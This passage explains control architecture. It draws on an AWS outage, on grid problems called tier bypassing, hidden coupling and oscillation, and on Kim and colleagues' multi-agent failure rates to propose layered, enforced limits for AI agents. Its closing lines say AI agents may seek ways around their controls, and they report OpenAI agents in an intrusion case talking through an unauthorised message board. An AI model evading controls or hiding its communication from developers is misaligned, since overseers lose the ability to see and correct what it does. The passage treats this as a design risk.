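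Each device also needs one clear source of commands. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, gave an example in its account of an outage in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. One program produced lists of internet addresses that directed customers to a database service. For reliability, three copies of a second program could each apply a list. One copy was running unusually slowly and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the service with no addresses.

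Customers could not reach the database for almost three hours, and other services took about 14 hours to recover fully. Using three copies removed one single point of failure, but each copy had authority over the same record and did not check what the others had just done. Rejecting any list older than the current one at the time of the write would have prevented the conflict.

#### When an instruction skips a layer

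In power grids, a similar conflict can arise when a company sends commands directly to household devices without going through the local network operator. Taft calls this *tier bypassing*. Suppose a street's transformer can supply 400 kW and the homes are using 250 kW. A company that trades on the national market tells 50 home batteries on the street to charge at 5 kW each, which raises the load to 500 kW. The local controller detects the overload and stops some batteries from charging. The company then finds it has bought too little power and sends the command again.

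In a layered arrangement, the company would ask the local controller for 250 kW of charging. The controller would offer 150 kW, enough for 30 batteries, and the company would look for the remaining 100 kW on other streets.

Taft warns that companies can also interfere with one another without sending commands to the same device. If two of them control batteries on the same wires, one company's actions change the voltage that the other's devices measure. Taft calls this *hidden coupling*. It creates an unplanned feedback loop that may go unnoticed until the devices behave unexpectedly.

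When every decision passes through several organisations, their delays add up. If three organisations each process information every five minutes, a measurement may be 15 minutes old when it becomes a command. As in the hourly price loop, a correction based on old information can be too large and start an oscillation. According to Taft, prices have oscillated in trials of transactive control, and so have limits on how much solar power homes may feed into the grid. The danger is greatest when controllers act every 15 minutes or more often. Day-ahead demand response may be slow enough to avoid it.

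Taft advises against suppressing the oscillations with improvised filters or with very tight limits, which waste much of what the devices could contribute. Taft instead recommends removing unnecessary loops and agreeing in advance how each layer will coordinate the one below. This is an engineer's judgement, and Taft gives no figures for how often bypassed layers cause failures or how much the proposed structure would reduce them.

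Experiments by Kim and colleagues offer a limited parallel for AI. The researchers also tested a hybrid team, in which agents took instructions from an orchestrator and could message one another directly. Coordination failures, such as misunderstandings and conflicts over tasks, occurred in 12.4 per cent of cases in the hybrid team, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralised teams and 3.2 per cent in distributed ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the hybrid arrangement's complexity, but they did not test whether clearer authority over each task would have helped.

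Developers could apply the same principles to AI agents. An orchestrator would set each agent's budget and access, separate software would enforce fixed limits that the orchestrator could not change, and only one agent at a time could alter a given file or account. The fixed limits would also restrict the effects of a mistaken command from the orchestrator. But most recorded grid failures involved simple automatic devices rather than AI, so experience with grids cannot show that these layers would hold. Unlike a home battery, an AI agent may look for a way around its controls. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, communicated through a message board that their developers had not authorised.
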